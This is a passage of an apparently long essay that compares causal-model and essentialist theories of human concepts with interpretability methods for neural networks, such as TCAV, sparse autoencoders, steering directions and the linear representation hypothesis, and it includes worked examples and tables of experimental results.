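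Strevens and the essentialists disagree less than it seems, at least if the essence is only a placeholder. Essentialists hold that children believe something inside cows, whatever it is, makes them moo, while Strevens holds that children believe being a cow makes them moo. Either way, children have a causal belief that a plain list of features would leave out, so it matters little to the theory-theory which account is right.

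Malt's objection is more serious because it concerns what makes something a member of a category. In *Water Is Not H₂O* (1994), the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people to estimate how much H₂O various liquids contain. If people call a liquid water when it has enough H₂O, the liquids they call water should get higher estimates than those they don't. But her participants put tea at about 90 per cent and swamp water at only about 70. A liquid's source, location and use also helped to predict whether people called it water.

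An essentialist can answer that tea is mostly water, and that people call it tea because of how they make and use it. "Water" would then have two uses, one for a substance and one for a class of everyday liquids, and only the first would depend on chemical composition. This reply is plausible, but it makes essentialism an account of only one way people use the concept WATER and leaves the other to a different theory.

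The same problem arises for animals, where essentialism should do best. In *Metamorphosis*, Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007) used two stories of a kind that Rips devised in 1989. In one, an accident changes a bird-like creature so that it looks and behaves like an insect. In the other, young, bird-like sorps mature into insect-like doons, whose offspring are sorps again. Someone who classifies by hidden nature should say that the creature in the accident is still a bird, and that a sorp is an insect even while it looks like a bird. Someone who classifies by appearance should give the opposite answers.

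Participants rated how similar each creature was to a bird or an insect, how typical it was and which of the two it was likely to be. Hampton and colleagues wanted to compare strict essentialism with causal homeostasis, a looser idea in which a kind's features stay together because causes connect and sustain them. If people think in terms of causal homeostasis, they might judge that an animal no longer belongs to its kind once enough of its features change. Some participants classified by the hidden nature, but appearance and behaviour influenced many others, so an average rating can conceal two different ways of classifying.

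### From an essence to a causal graph

Causal graphs can represent several of these positions. An essentialist's graph has a single hidden cause with an arrow to each visible feature. The graph for flu has this shape, whether the hidden cause is labeled "virus" or "whatever it is that flu patients have". In a causal homeostasis graph, some of the arrows run between the visible features. The causal-model theory of categories allows both shapes, among many others, and treats an essence as one kind of common cause.

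Bob Rehder, who developed the theory, had first tested whether there is something special about the essentialist structure, in which one feature causes most of the others. The hypothesis in his dissertation, *The Essence of Categories* (1998), was that people should learn categories with this structure easily, generalise new properties across them more strongly, and classify items in the way that essentialism predicts. Only the prediction about classification held. People also classified in the essentialist way when most of the features caused a single one, so they can apparently treat a feature like an essence even if it doesn't cause all the others.

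Rehder, in *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets* (2001), puts the theory in terms of probability. People judge that an item belongs to a category to the extent that the category's causal graph was likely to produce its combination of features. For one cause C and one effect E, the calculation needs three numbers:

- c, the base rate, is the probability that a member of the category has the cause.
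- m, the causal strength, is the probability that the cause produces the effect when it is present.
- b is the probability that background causes, which the graph leaves out, produce the effect.

A member that has the cause will lack the effect only if the cause fails to produce it and the background causes fail as well. The theory treats these failures as independent, so their probabilities multiply:

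P(E given C) = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − b) = m + b − mb

Suppose, as an invented example, that 75 per cent of flu patients have inflamed airways, that the inflammation produces a cough with strength 0.8, and that background causes such as smoking produce a cough with probability 0.2. A flu patient with inflamed airways then has a cough with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. The table gives the probability of each combination of the two features among flu patients. For comparison, the last column removes the link between the features but keeps inflammation at 75 per cent and coughs at 68 per cent.

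| Flu patient | Formula | Probability | Probability without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflamed airways and a cough | c(m + b − mb) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Inflamed airways only | c(1 − m)(1 − b) | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Cough only | (1 − c)b | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Neither | (1 − c)(1 − b) | 0.20 | 0.08 |

A patient with neither feature fits this model of flu better than a patient with only one, even though she has less in common with the typical patient. Her lack of a cough is unsurprising because her airways are not inflamed. The patient who only coughs must have got her cough from something else, and in the patient with inflamed airways and no cough, the inflammation failed to have its usual effect. The last column shows the effect of the link between inflammation and coughing, which adds 0.12 to each case in which the features match and subtracts 0.12 from each case in which they don't. Without the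 link, the patient with neither feature would be the least likely of the four.

The order depends on the numbers. "Neither" is more probable than "cough only" whenever b is below 0.5. It is more probable than "inflamed airways only" when 1 − c is greater than c(1 − m), which is the same as

m > 2 − 1/c

When c is 0.75, the causal strength has to be above two-thirds for the patient with neither feature to be more probable than the patient with inflamed airways alone. If it were 0.6, the patient with inflamed airways alone would have a probability of 0.24 and would be the more probable of the two.

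These four probabilities do not determine the direction of causation either. A model in which coughing inflames the airways produces the same table if coughs have a base rate of 0.68, the causal link has a strength of about 0.88, and inflammation has a background probability of 0.375. An experiment therefore needs more than two features to test whether people care about the direction of causation.

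### Shrimp with the same features and different arrows

Rehder taught each of 108 University of Illinois students about one of six invented categories, each with four features. Lake Victoria Shrimp, for example, had a lot of a certain neurotransmitter and a long-lasting flight response. A third of the students learned that the first feature causes the other three, which is the essentialist causal structure. Another third learned that the first three features each cause the fourth. The rest learned the features with no causal links. All the students had to pass a test on the material without a mistake before continuing.

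The students then rated all 16 combinations of features from 0 to 100 for membership in the category. They had seen no examples beforehand, so they could not have counted how often the features occurred together. The table shows some of their average ratings.

| Features of the item | Feature 1 causes 2, 3 and 4 | Features 1, 2 and 3 cause 4 | No causal links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 90.8 | 91.0 | 75.6 |
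| All but feature 1 | 39.4 | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| All but feature 4 | 62.0 | 33.8 | 72.2 |
| Feature 1 only | 44.5 | 48.0 | 67.0 |
| Feature 4 only | 44.9 | 26.3 | 67.0 |
| None | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.7 |

For students who learned the first graph, a shrimp that lacks only feature 1 has three effects without their cause, and they gave it a rating of 39.4. For students who learned the second graph, the same shrimp has an effect and two of its three causes, and they gave it 71.0. The second group gave the lower rating to a shrimp that lacks only feature 4, because in the second graph all three causes are present but have failed to produce their effect.

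Rehder found differences in feature weights, and these two rows could partly reflect feature 1 having the most weight in one group and feature 4 in the other. But if each feature simply added to the rating, an item with none of them would be rated lowest. In the first group, that item got 60.0, while items with exactly one feature got between 42.8 and 46.1.

Psychologists call this a coherence effect. People rate an item more highly when its features fit the causal links, with a cause and its effect both present or both absent. This pattern matches the order in the flu table, but the students who had learned no causal links also rated the featureless item highly, perhaps because this experiment too used the "normal" wording. Comparing the groups gives better evidence, because learning the first graph lowered the rating of the featureless item by about 11 points and those of the one-feature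 items by about twice as much.

Rehder points out that counting each intact link as an extra feature, to preserve an additive feature list, would make the links symmetrical and ignore how they interact. In the second group, an item with the common effect and none of its causes was rated 26.3. Adding one cause raised the rating by about 30 points, while the second and third raised it by about 17 each, because one cause was already enough to make the effect much less puzzling. The causal model reproduces this pattern. Its predicted ratings were close to the real ones throughout; for the featureless item in the first group, for example, the prediction was 61.7. However, Rehder had fitted three probabilities and a scaling constant to each student's 16 ratings, so the match is less impressive than a prediction made in advance would have been.

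Marsh and Ahn thought that the word "normal" had both exaggerated the coherence effect and hidden the causal-status effect. Rehder and Kim (2008), in *The Role of Coherence in Causal-Based Categorization*, noticed that Marsh and Ahn had changed two things, because the version with opposites also told people how common the features were. Rehder and Kim told all 72 of their students that most members have each feature, and varied only the wording.

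Rehder and Kim measured coherence by fitting a regression for each student, with a term for whether a cause and its effect matched. In an earlier study by Rehder, the weight on that term was 7.3, so an item's rating was about 7 points higher if the two features matched and 7 points lower if they didn't. When Rehder and Kim used opposites, the coherence weights were more than twice as large as with "normal", and the causal-status effect disappeared. Marsh and Ahn had predicted the reverse. Both teams had combined opposites with information about how common the features were, so something else in their procedures must explain the different results.

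*Causal status meets coherence* may explain part of the disagreement. It reports that people gave extra weight to causes when the causal links joined typical features, and attended to coherence when the links joined atypical ones. Age seems to matter less. According to *The Development of Causal Categorization*, children classified mainly by coherence, whether causes always produced their effects or only tended to. Adults also relied mainly on coherence when causes always produced their effects, but gave causes some extra weight when they only tended to. Together, these studies make coherence look more robust than the causal-status effect.

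### Features we expect and features that give a category away

Rehder's formula gives the probability that an item has a set of features if it belongs to the category, but the students had to judge whether an item belongs, given its features. These can differ greatly. For example, someone with flu very likely has working legs, but that is a poor reason to think that she has flu.

In *Modulating the coherence effect in causal-based processing*, Marchant and Chaigneau (2020) told 48 undergraduates about a type of rock or a language disorder in which a cause produces its effect 70 per cent of the time. Half the students rated whether each case belonged to the category, and the other half rated whether it was to be expected. The coherence effect was large for expectation and small for membership. Most of the difference came from the case with neither the cause nor the effect.

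Marchant and Chaigneau add that a small coherence effect might not involve causal knowledge at all. In some exemplar models, each missing feature multiplies an item's similarity to the category by a fraction. If the fraction is 0.4, items with both features, one and neither have similarities of 1, 0.4 and 0.16. Losing the second feature therefore lowers similarity less than losing the first, which appears in a regression as a small coherence effect. But in these models, an item with neither feature is never more similar to the category than an item with one, so only a large coherence effect is clear evidence of causal reasoning.

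Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *A Context-Dependent Bayesian Account for Causal-Based Categorization*, repeated the comparison with an invented strain of flu. Participants learned that some patients have a protein called SP-2 in their blood, that some have difficulty breathing, and that the protein causes the difficulty in 75 per cent of the infected people who have it. They then rated cases on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who judged what to expect gave the case with neither feature 5.09, second only to the case with both. Those who judged membership gave it 2.50, the lowest rating.

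To explain this, Marchant and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which turns one kind of probability into the other. For the example of inflamed airways and coughs, the rule is

P(flu given features) = P(features given flu) × P(flu) / P(features)

The denominator covers everyone with those features, including people who do not have flu. Most healthy people have neither inflamed airways nor a cough, so lacking both is a poor sign of flu even if plenty of flu patients lack both. For their own model, Marchant and colleagues assumed that one case in five belongs to the category. Outside it, they gave the cause a base rate of 0.1, a strength of 0.2 and a background probability of 0.1 for the effect. With those values, a person who has neither feature belongs to the category with probability

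0.2 × 0.20 / (0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.81) = 0.06

The table shows the results of the invented flu example next to the ratings for SP-2 and breathing difficulty. The two examples have different numbers, so only the order of the rows can be compared.

| Case | P(features given flu) | Rating, "expected?" | P(flu given features) | Rating, "belongs?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.63 | 6.73 | 0.85 | 6.42 |
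| Cause only | 0.12 | 4.27 | 0.29 | 4.17 |
| Effect only | 0.05 | 3.73 | 0.12 | 3.33 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 5.09 | 0.06 | 2.50 |

When people judge what to expect of a category member, their ratings follow the order that the causal model predicts. When they judge membership, "neither" drops from second place to last, which the model also predicts once it includes other categories.

A person who only counted features would also put "neither" last, but she would have no reason to change her answer when the causal link gets stronger. In the same experiment, other participants learned that the protein causes breathing difficulty in every infected person who has it. Their average membership rating for a patient with the protein and no breathing difficulty was 3.00, compared with 4.17 among participants who were told 75 per cent. Each average comes from only about a dozen people, whose answers varied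 a lot. In a larger experiment with 96 participants, Marchant and colleagues again found that coherence mattered less to judgements of membership, and that people adjusted both kinds of judgement to how common each feature was in the category.

Across the two experiments about flu, a model that used a different probability for each question fitted the average ratings better than models that used the same probability for both. Its typical error was 0.47 points on the 7-point scale, compared with 0.57 and 0.59. In an initial experiment with 24 people, however, it predicted held-out ratings less accurately than the other models did.

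In all these studies, people read about the causes. Marchant, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Categorizing perceived causal events*, instead showed 46 people 3D animations. A blue block slides into a red cube, and the cube then slides and falls off the edge of a surface. The researchers called this a "self-retracting mechanism". People who had watched only this event thought a video in which nothing moved was the least likely of the four cases to show the mechanism. Others had also watched the motionless video during training, and rated it about as highly as the videos in which only one of the two things happened. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how often people saw each video and concluded that frequency did not explain the first result.

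They conclude from this that seeing a cause at work once is not enough to make people reason as the causal-model theory predicts. That may be right, but their participants were judging category membership, and two motionless blocks are weak evidence of any particular mechanism. By Bayes' rule, we should therefore expect a low rating even from someone who fully understood the collision.

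## The case for explaining networks with directions and sets of examples

Researchers who explain networks with directions could accept all of these findings, because the findings are about people. These researchers want to explain which differences between inputs change a network's output, in terms that the network's users understand. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A common alternative is a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel of an image affects the output. But doctors don't think about an eye one pixel at a time, and a user would have to look at many maps to learn anything about a whole class of images. TCAV gives one number for each pair of a concept and a class, such as stripes and zebras.

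### From examples to a score

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its network relies on coughing when it predicts that a patient will need a bed. An analyst who used TCAV would take these steps:

1. She collects a set of notes that describe a cough, and a contrast set of notes picked at random.
2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer.
3. She trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1 and pointing to the side with the coughs, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
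4. For each note about a patient who needed a bed, she calculates how quickly the network's score for "needs a bed" would rise if the activations moved a tiny distance along the CAV.
5. She works out the share of these notes for which the score would rise. This share is the TCAV score.
6. She repeats the procedure with new random contrast sets, typically 500 times, and tests whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

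The last step is there because any collection of notes, even a random one, will produce a CAV.

Let f(x) be the activations for note x, h the part of the network that turns activations into the score, and v the CAV. The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how steeply the score rises with each unit's activation. The TCAV score is

(number of notes in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of notes in the class)

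To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the layer has only two units, h multiplies their activations together, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Four notes might give these results:

| Activations | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| (−3, 1) | (1, −3) | −1.8 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the third value were 70, because only the signs count. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take the sizes into account. The score also depends on the curvature of h. If h were linear, the gradient would be the same for every note and the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1.

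An analyst can also replace the random contrast set with examples of related concepts. This helps when two concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, have similar CAVs and she wants to know which one matters more.

### Zebras, cucumbers and retinas

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Neither had "striped" among its labels, but of the textures tested, stripes mattered most for the class "zebra". In one layer of GoogLeNet, dots also got a high score for zebras, but the significance test rejected those CAVs. By the same measure, red mattered for fire engines and the concept "female" mattered for aprons. Using only 30 search-engine pictures per concept, they found that arms mattered more than other concepts for dumbbells, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often show people holding them.

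Most people would have guessed that stripes matter for recognising zebras, so the zebra result can't show that the method works. Kim and colleagues therefore trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom. The word was always correct for one network and wrong in varying proportions of the pictures for the others. They then tested the networks on photographs without words to find out whether each relied on the photograph or the word. All four recognised cabs mainly from the photograph. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable words relied more on the photograph. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

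They also showed saliency maps for two of these networks to 50 people, who identified the more important of the two concepts only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The original experiment gave people only saliency maps, although Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, say that people were almost always right when they saw TCAV scores instead. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can identify what a network relies on, but it doesn't show that users understand the scores.

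Kim and colleagues tested a network that looks at a photograph of the retina and predicts the grade of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for got high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign got a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that is more common at grade 2 also got a fairly high score, which fitted the network's frequent mistake of grading mild cases as 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

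### Averages, image patches and sparse features

A direction need not come from a classifier. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compare several ways to find one, and the simplest is the difference of means:

w = (average activations for the examples) − (average activations for the contrast set)

This method represents the concept as the difference between the two averages. If the threshold is halfway between them, the method classifies a note as a cough note exactly when its activations are closer to the cough average. That makes it a prototype model in Rosch's sense, with the network's units in place of features such as feathers and beaks. Lee and colleagues describe a study of abusive language that used only the average of the positive examples, so that the results would depend less on which random contrast examples were chosen.

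Both methods need someone to think of the concept first. Automatic concept-based explanations (ACE), a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, removes this requirement for images. As *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) explains, ACE cuts the images of a class into patches, groups patches that produce similar activations, discards the outliers and calculates a TCAV score for each group. In pictures of police vans, for example, patches of asphalt form a group because nearly every picture contains some, while ACE discards grass that appears in only one picture. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool that uses ACE, by default takes 50 images per class, cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, and sorts the roughly 7,250 patches into ten groups. Each group is a concept, and its centre serves as the CAV, according to *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022). A person still has to look at the patches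 to identify what they show.

Sparse autoencoders don't need classes either. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat one as a large set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. The autoencoder is a small network that turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list of feature values z, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(xA + a)

x̂ = zB + b

Training adjusts the matrices A and B and the constants a and b to make the rebuilding error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping most entries of z at zero. The function σ sets small values to zero. The concept is usually a row of B, the direction that a feature adds to the activations when active. In the autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used, only about 10 of some 131,000 features were active at a time. Researchers then have to label each feature, often with a language model.

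A layer with 500 units can represent more than 500 concepts. At most 500 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly at right angles, and they interfere little if few are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store this way, with a linear probe still able to recover them, can grow exponentially with the number of units.

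### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that people use the phrase to mean three things. The first is that pairs of words that differ in the same way, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ by parallel vectors. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector to the activations can change the concept without changing others.

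For Park and colleagues, a concept is any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation. Language is an example, because a model can switch from English to French without changing what it is talking about. Their model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, whose probability is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). If the next word has to be "queen" or "king", then

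log (P(queen) / P(king)) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the difference between the vectors points in the same direction g for every such pair, the right-hand side is λ · g times a positive number that depends on the pair. A linear probe computes this kind of score, so the idea about parallel vectors implies the one about measurement. An actual probe might do worse than g, because if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for "male" could partly learn to detect French, whereas g would not pick up the correlation.

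To change the concept, we add a vector u to λ. This raises the odds of "queen" over "king" if u · g is positive, and doesn't change the odds of French over English if u is at right angles to the direction for French. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They require u to leave unchanged every concept that is causally separable from the one being changed. "Causal" here refers to a concept's effect on the next word, not to whether one concept causes another, as the virus causes the cough.

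The vector g that measures a concept and the vector u that changes it need not be the same. It is also unclear what the angle between two concepts means, because we could stretch the space of γ and shrink the space of λ to compensate without altering any of the model's predictions. Park and colleagues therefore choose a different inner product, under which causally separable concepts are at right angles:

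⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ g′

Cov(γ) is the covariance of the vectors for all words in the vocabulary. With this inner product, g and u become the same vector. Park and colleagues report evidence for such directions in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

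Some concepts, such as ANIMAL, have no natural opposite to pair with. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to cover them by giving a feature such as "is an animal" its own vector. A concept with several values, such as the classes of animals, becomes a shape with one corner for each value. The shape is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four, provided the model can give the values any combination of probabilities.

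The theory also says how a general concept relates to a more specific one. If **a** is the vector for "animal" and **m** the one for "mammal", then the step from **a** to **m** is at right angles to **a**. The same holds for **b**, the vector for "bird", so

**a** · **m** = **a** · **a** = **a** · **b**

and **a** · (**b** − **m**) = 0. Changing a mammal into a bird therefore leaves "animal" untouched. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and found this pattern in Google's Gemma model. Park and colleagues also compared the result with shuffled vectors as a control.

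Researchers dispute how much this shows. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the shapes and right angles follow trivially from the space having so many dimensions. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the hierarchical pattern is real and robust but denies that it requires exact right angles. The pattern also appears in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from which words occur near each other. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues could only handle concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, and extends the analysis to longer names, such as Babe Ruth under the concept "baseball player".

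If the co-occurrence account is right, a theory-theorist has less reason to be impressed by a hierarchy of kinds. The hierarchy has more structure than a feature list, but a model could learn it from correlations between words, and Murphy and Medin thought correlations were not enough to make a concept coherent. Knowing that a bird is an animal is also different from knowing why birds have wings.

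### How well directions detect and steer

AxBench tests whether a direction can detect a concept in text and whether steering, which means adding the direction to a model's activations, makes the model write about that concept. Wu and colleagues used two versions of Gemma 2, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts for each of four layers. They trained the methods that need training on 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test included difficult negative examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

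The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that leaves out the concept gets 0 however fluent it is. The table gives averages over the four layers.

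| Method | Detection | Steering | Steering wins against sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
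| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – | – |

Directions detected concepts very well. The difference of means, the linear probe and Wu and colleagues' new method, ReFT-r1, did about equally well, and slightly better than asking a language model. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the texts can't have been very hard to tell apart. High scores on them don't show that a direction captures much more of a concept than its vocabulary.

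Steering was much less successful. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and nearly the worst for steering. One likely reason is that the best direction for telling two groups apart is often not the direction in which their averages differ. Suppose one unit's activation is s + n and another's is n, where n is noise and s is 1 for notes with a cough and 0 for the rest. A probe can recover s perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). The two groups differ on average only in the first unit, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction would also lower the second unit's activation, which is unrelated to coughing. Jørgensen and Hansen use a more general version of this point to explain why they take a sparse autoencoder's concepts from B, which rebuilds the activations, instead of from A, which detects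 the features.

The autoencoders' poor results may be partly due to their labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from labels written by a language model, and they acknowledge that such labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", by finding features that were active on posts with that tag, and kept up to 50 matches per forum. With these labels, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several forums but remained below prompting. A hundred random features with their old labels did about as badly as before.

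This shows that some features steer well, but the average feature may not, since Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that the concepts had become easier. The features still steered well when Jørgensen and Hansen selected them only by their match with the tags, without testing their effect on the output, and this result matters more for the dispute about concepts. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "*controlled damage*" to the model and think it is mainly useful for research. The models in both studies are small, and in AxBench prompting improved greatly from the smaller model to the larger one, while the difference of means did not.

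### What a defender has to claim

A defender of directions doesn't need to show that they do everything a concept does for a person. If coughs have a TCAV score of 0.9, then for nine out of ten patients who needed a bed, a small step along the CAV would raise the network's score. The hospital can use this information without a theory of concepts. The doctor who blames a virus for flu and the one who blames cold air would get the same CAV. A defender would call that an advantage, because the network's response to the notes doesn't depend on which doctor is right.

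Examples also let people ask about concepts they can't define in words. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting hairstyles and textures to define "curly". A nurse who recognises a worrying cough but can't explain what makes it worrying could still collect examples. The illusion of explanatory depth suggests that she often couldn't use a method that required her to write down a causal theory first.

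A defender can also answer Murphy and Medin's objection to similarity, because training has already determined which properties count for the network. Two notes are similar if they produce similar activations, and we can measure this regardless of how much else they have in common. For example, the asphalt under police vans is not part of anyone's concept of a police van, but if a network relies on it, the network's users should know.

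Similarly, when Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Being a CEO depends on a person's job, not their clothes, so this direction is a poor account of the concept CEO. Kim and colleagues suggest using such rankings to find biases in the images used to learn a CAV.

TCAV alone can't tell us whether an analyst has overlooked an important concept. Yeh and colleagues recommend checking completeness with a score of this form:

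(accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

If the model is 90 per cent accurate, guessing is 50 per cent accurate, and the best classifier using only the concept scores is 80 per cent accurate, completeness is 0.75. Leaving out a single concept can greatly reduce completeness. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, the output depends on whether an odd number of independent yes-or-no features are present. All the features together have a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one of them reduces it to 0.

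Some authors claim more than this defence requires. Kim and colleagues write that humans "work in a different vector space" whose vectors correspond to human concepts, and that interpreting a network means translating from its space into ours. Yeh and colleagues loosely relate concepts to groups of similar examples, and justify concept-based explanations by saying that people often reason with concepts. This is the similarity view of concepts, which has trouble explaining why people who learned the same shrimp features but different causal links between them judged the shrimp differently.

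The defence works without these claims, but only if the user interprets the labels correctly. The doctor in the retina study could do this because she already knew which signs belong to which stage of the disease. Someone who reads that "flu" has a high score for "needs a bed" may also draw on what she knows about flu, and expect the network to lower its prediction when a note says that an antiviral drug has stopped the virus, but the TCAV score is not evidence that it will.

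## The case that vectors can represent theories

The network might still lower its prediction for that patient, because it can store much more about flu than a TCAV score measures. Some cognitive scientists therefore argue that the theory-theory is no objection to vectors as such. They say a system built only from lists of numbers can hold causal and explanatory knowledge, or at least behave as though it did.

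### A network that learns what goes together

In *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2008), Rogers and McClelland summarise their 2004 book. They use a small network with no theory built in to try to explain the findings that turned psychologists away from similarity and towards the theory-theory. They also complain that theory-theorists have offered principles for designing clever experiments but no mechanism. That criticism is fair to much of the early work, but less so to Rehder's causal models, which at least give a formula for judging category membership.

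The network, which David Rumelhart designed, learns facts about eight living things, including a pine, a rose, a robin and a canary. It works as follows:

1. There is one input unit for each thing and one for each relation, such as "can". To ask what a canary can do, the researcher switches on "canary" and "can".
2. The canary unit activates a layer of representation units. Each unit there multiplies its inputs by connection weights, adds them up and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.
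3. Those activations and the relation together drive a further layer, which drives the output units. The right answers here are "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".
4. A training algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts every weight slightly.

The inputs for a robin and a canary are no more alike than those for a robin and a rose. After training, the robin and the canary produce similar patterns in the representation layer, because similar patterns make it easier for the network to give the answers that are correct for both birds.

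Rogers and McClelland's explanation is coherent covariation, the tendency of a whole group of properties to occur together. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a network learns about eight animals and eight features, and that each feature belongs to half of the animals. Four of the features, such as feathers and a beak, always belong to the same four animals. The other four are unrelated to these and to one another. All eight features are equally common, so frequency gives the network no reason to learn any of them first. But if we write 1 where an animal has a feature and −1 where it doesn't, a pattern that k features share across n animals has a strength of √(kn). The strengths are

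feathers, beak and so on: √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7

each unrelated feature: √(1 × 8) ≈ 2.8

Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli proved in 2019 that the time a simplified, linear version of such a network takes to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength. The linear version would therefore learn the bird features in about half the time.

This is a good answer to part of Murphy and Medin's argument. An otter shares dozens of properties with other otters, while the things on the left side of a desk share only their location. A network that represents otters alike therefore improves many of its predictions at once. Murphy and Medin also thought there were too many correlations for anyone to keep track of. The network never has to list them, because each change to the weights reduces the error on all the outputs together, and the changes that help with many outputs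 have the most effect.

The same process can make a feature important in one domain and unimportant in another. Suppose trees are large and flowers are small, but animals of every kind come in all sizes. Size then predicts a lot about a plant and very little about an animal. A network trained on these facts will represent large and small plants quite differently, but an animal's size will have little effect on its representation. A theory-theorist would attribute this difference to what people believe about plants and animals, whereas Rogers and McClelland attribute it to general-purpose learning that starts without any knowledge of either domain.

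### What the network leaves out

However, the modeller decides which properties count before training starts. The output units stand for properties such as flying and singing, but none stands for being unable to hear, which a plum and a lawnmower have in common. Rogers and McClelland acknowledged that the model's features were a limitation, and Jain, Lake and Gureckis adapt it to work with raw pixels in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*. This removes one of the modeller's choices, but whoever designs the training still decides what the network has to predict.

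Covariation also has no direction, so it doesn't distinguish a cause from its effect. Rogers and McClelland's broader theory does somewhat better, because it includes learning from events. They describe a child who watches a robin fly away as a cat approaches and gradually comes to expect this. The order of events provides some information about causes. But if an illness causes a fever and then a cough a day later, the fever predicts the cough even though bringing the fever down would not prevent the cough.

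Rehder's shrimp study is a harder case for Rumelhart's network. The students in it rated the shrimp after reading what caused what, without seeing any examples. The network cannot take in such sentences, because it learns by making many small changes in response to examples.

Several commentators on the 2008 summary were unconvinced. Gary Marcus and Frank Keil called the models underconstrained, incomplete and psychologically implausible. *Time for a re-think* grants that the networks mimic many aspects of how people acquire knowledge, but recommends rational models instead because the networks' problems are so acute. Rational models start from what a good reasoner should conclude from the evidence. Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum argued that models with explicit structures, such as taxonomic trees, can explain many of the same findings. They added that the two approaches may be compatible,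 since they describe the mind at different levels. If so, the network would implement a theory rather than replace it.

### Meaning from a role in a computation

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, take roughly this position. They want to keep theories, definitions and symbols, and argue that vectors can provide all three, along with the graded similarity that prototype theorists care about.

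Their account of how a vector gets its meaning starts from fractions. Most computer processors have whole numbers but no fractions, so a programmer can represent a/b by the pair (a, b) and write rules for it:

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + bc, bd)

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac, bd)

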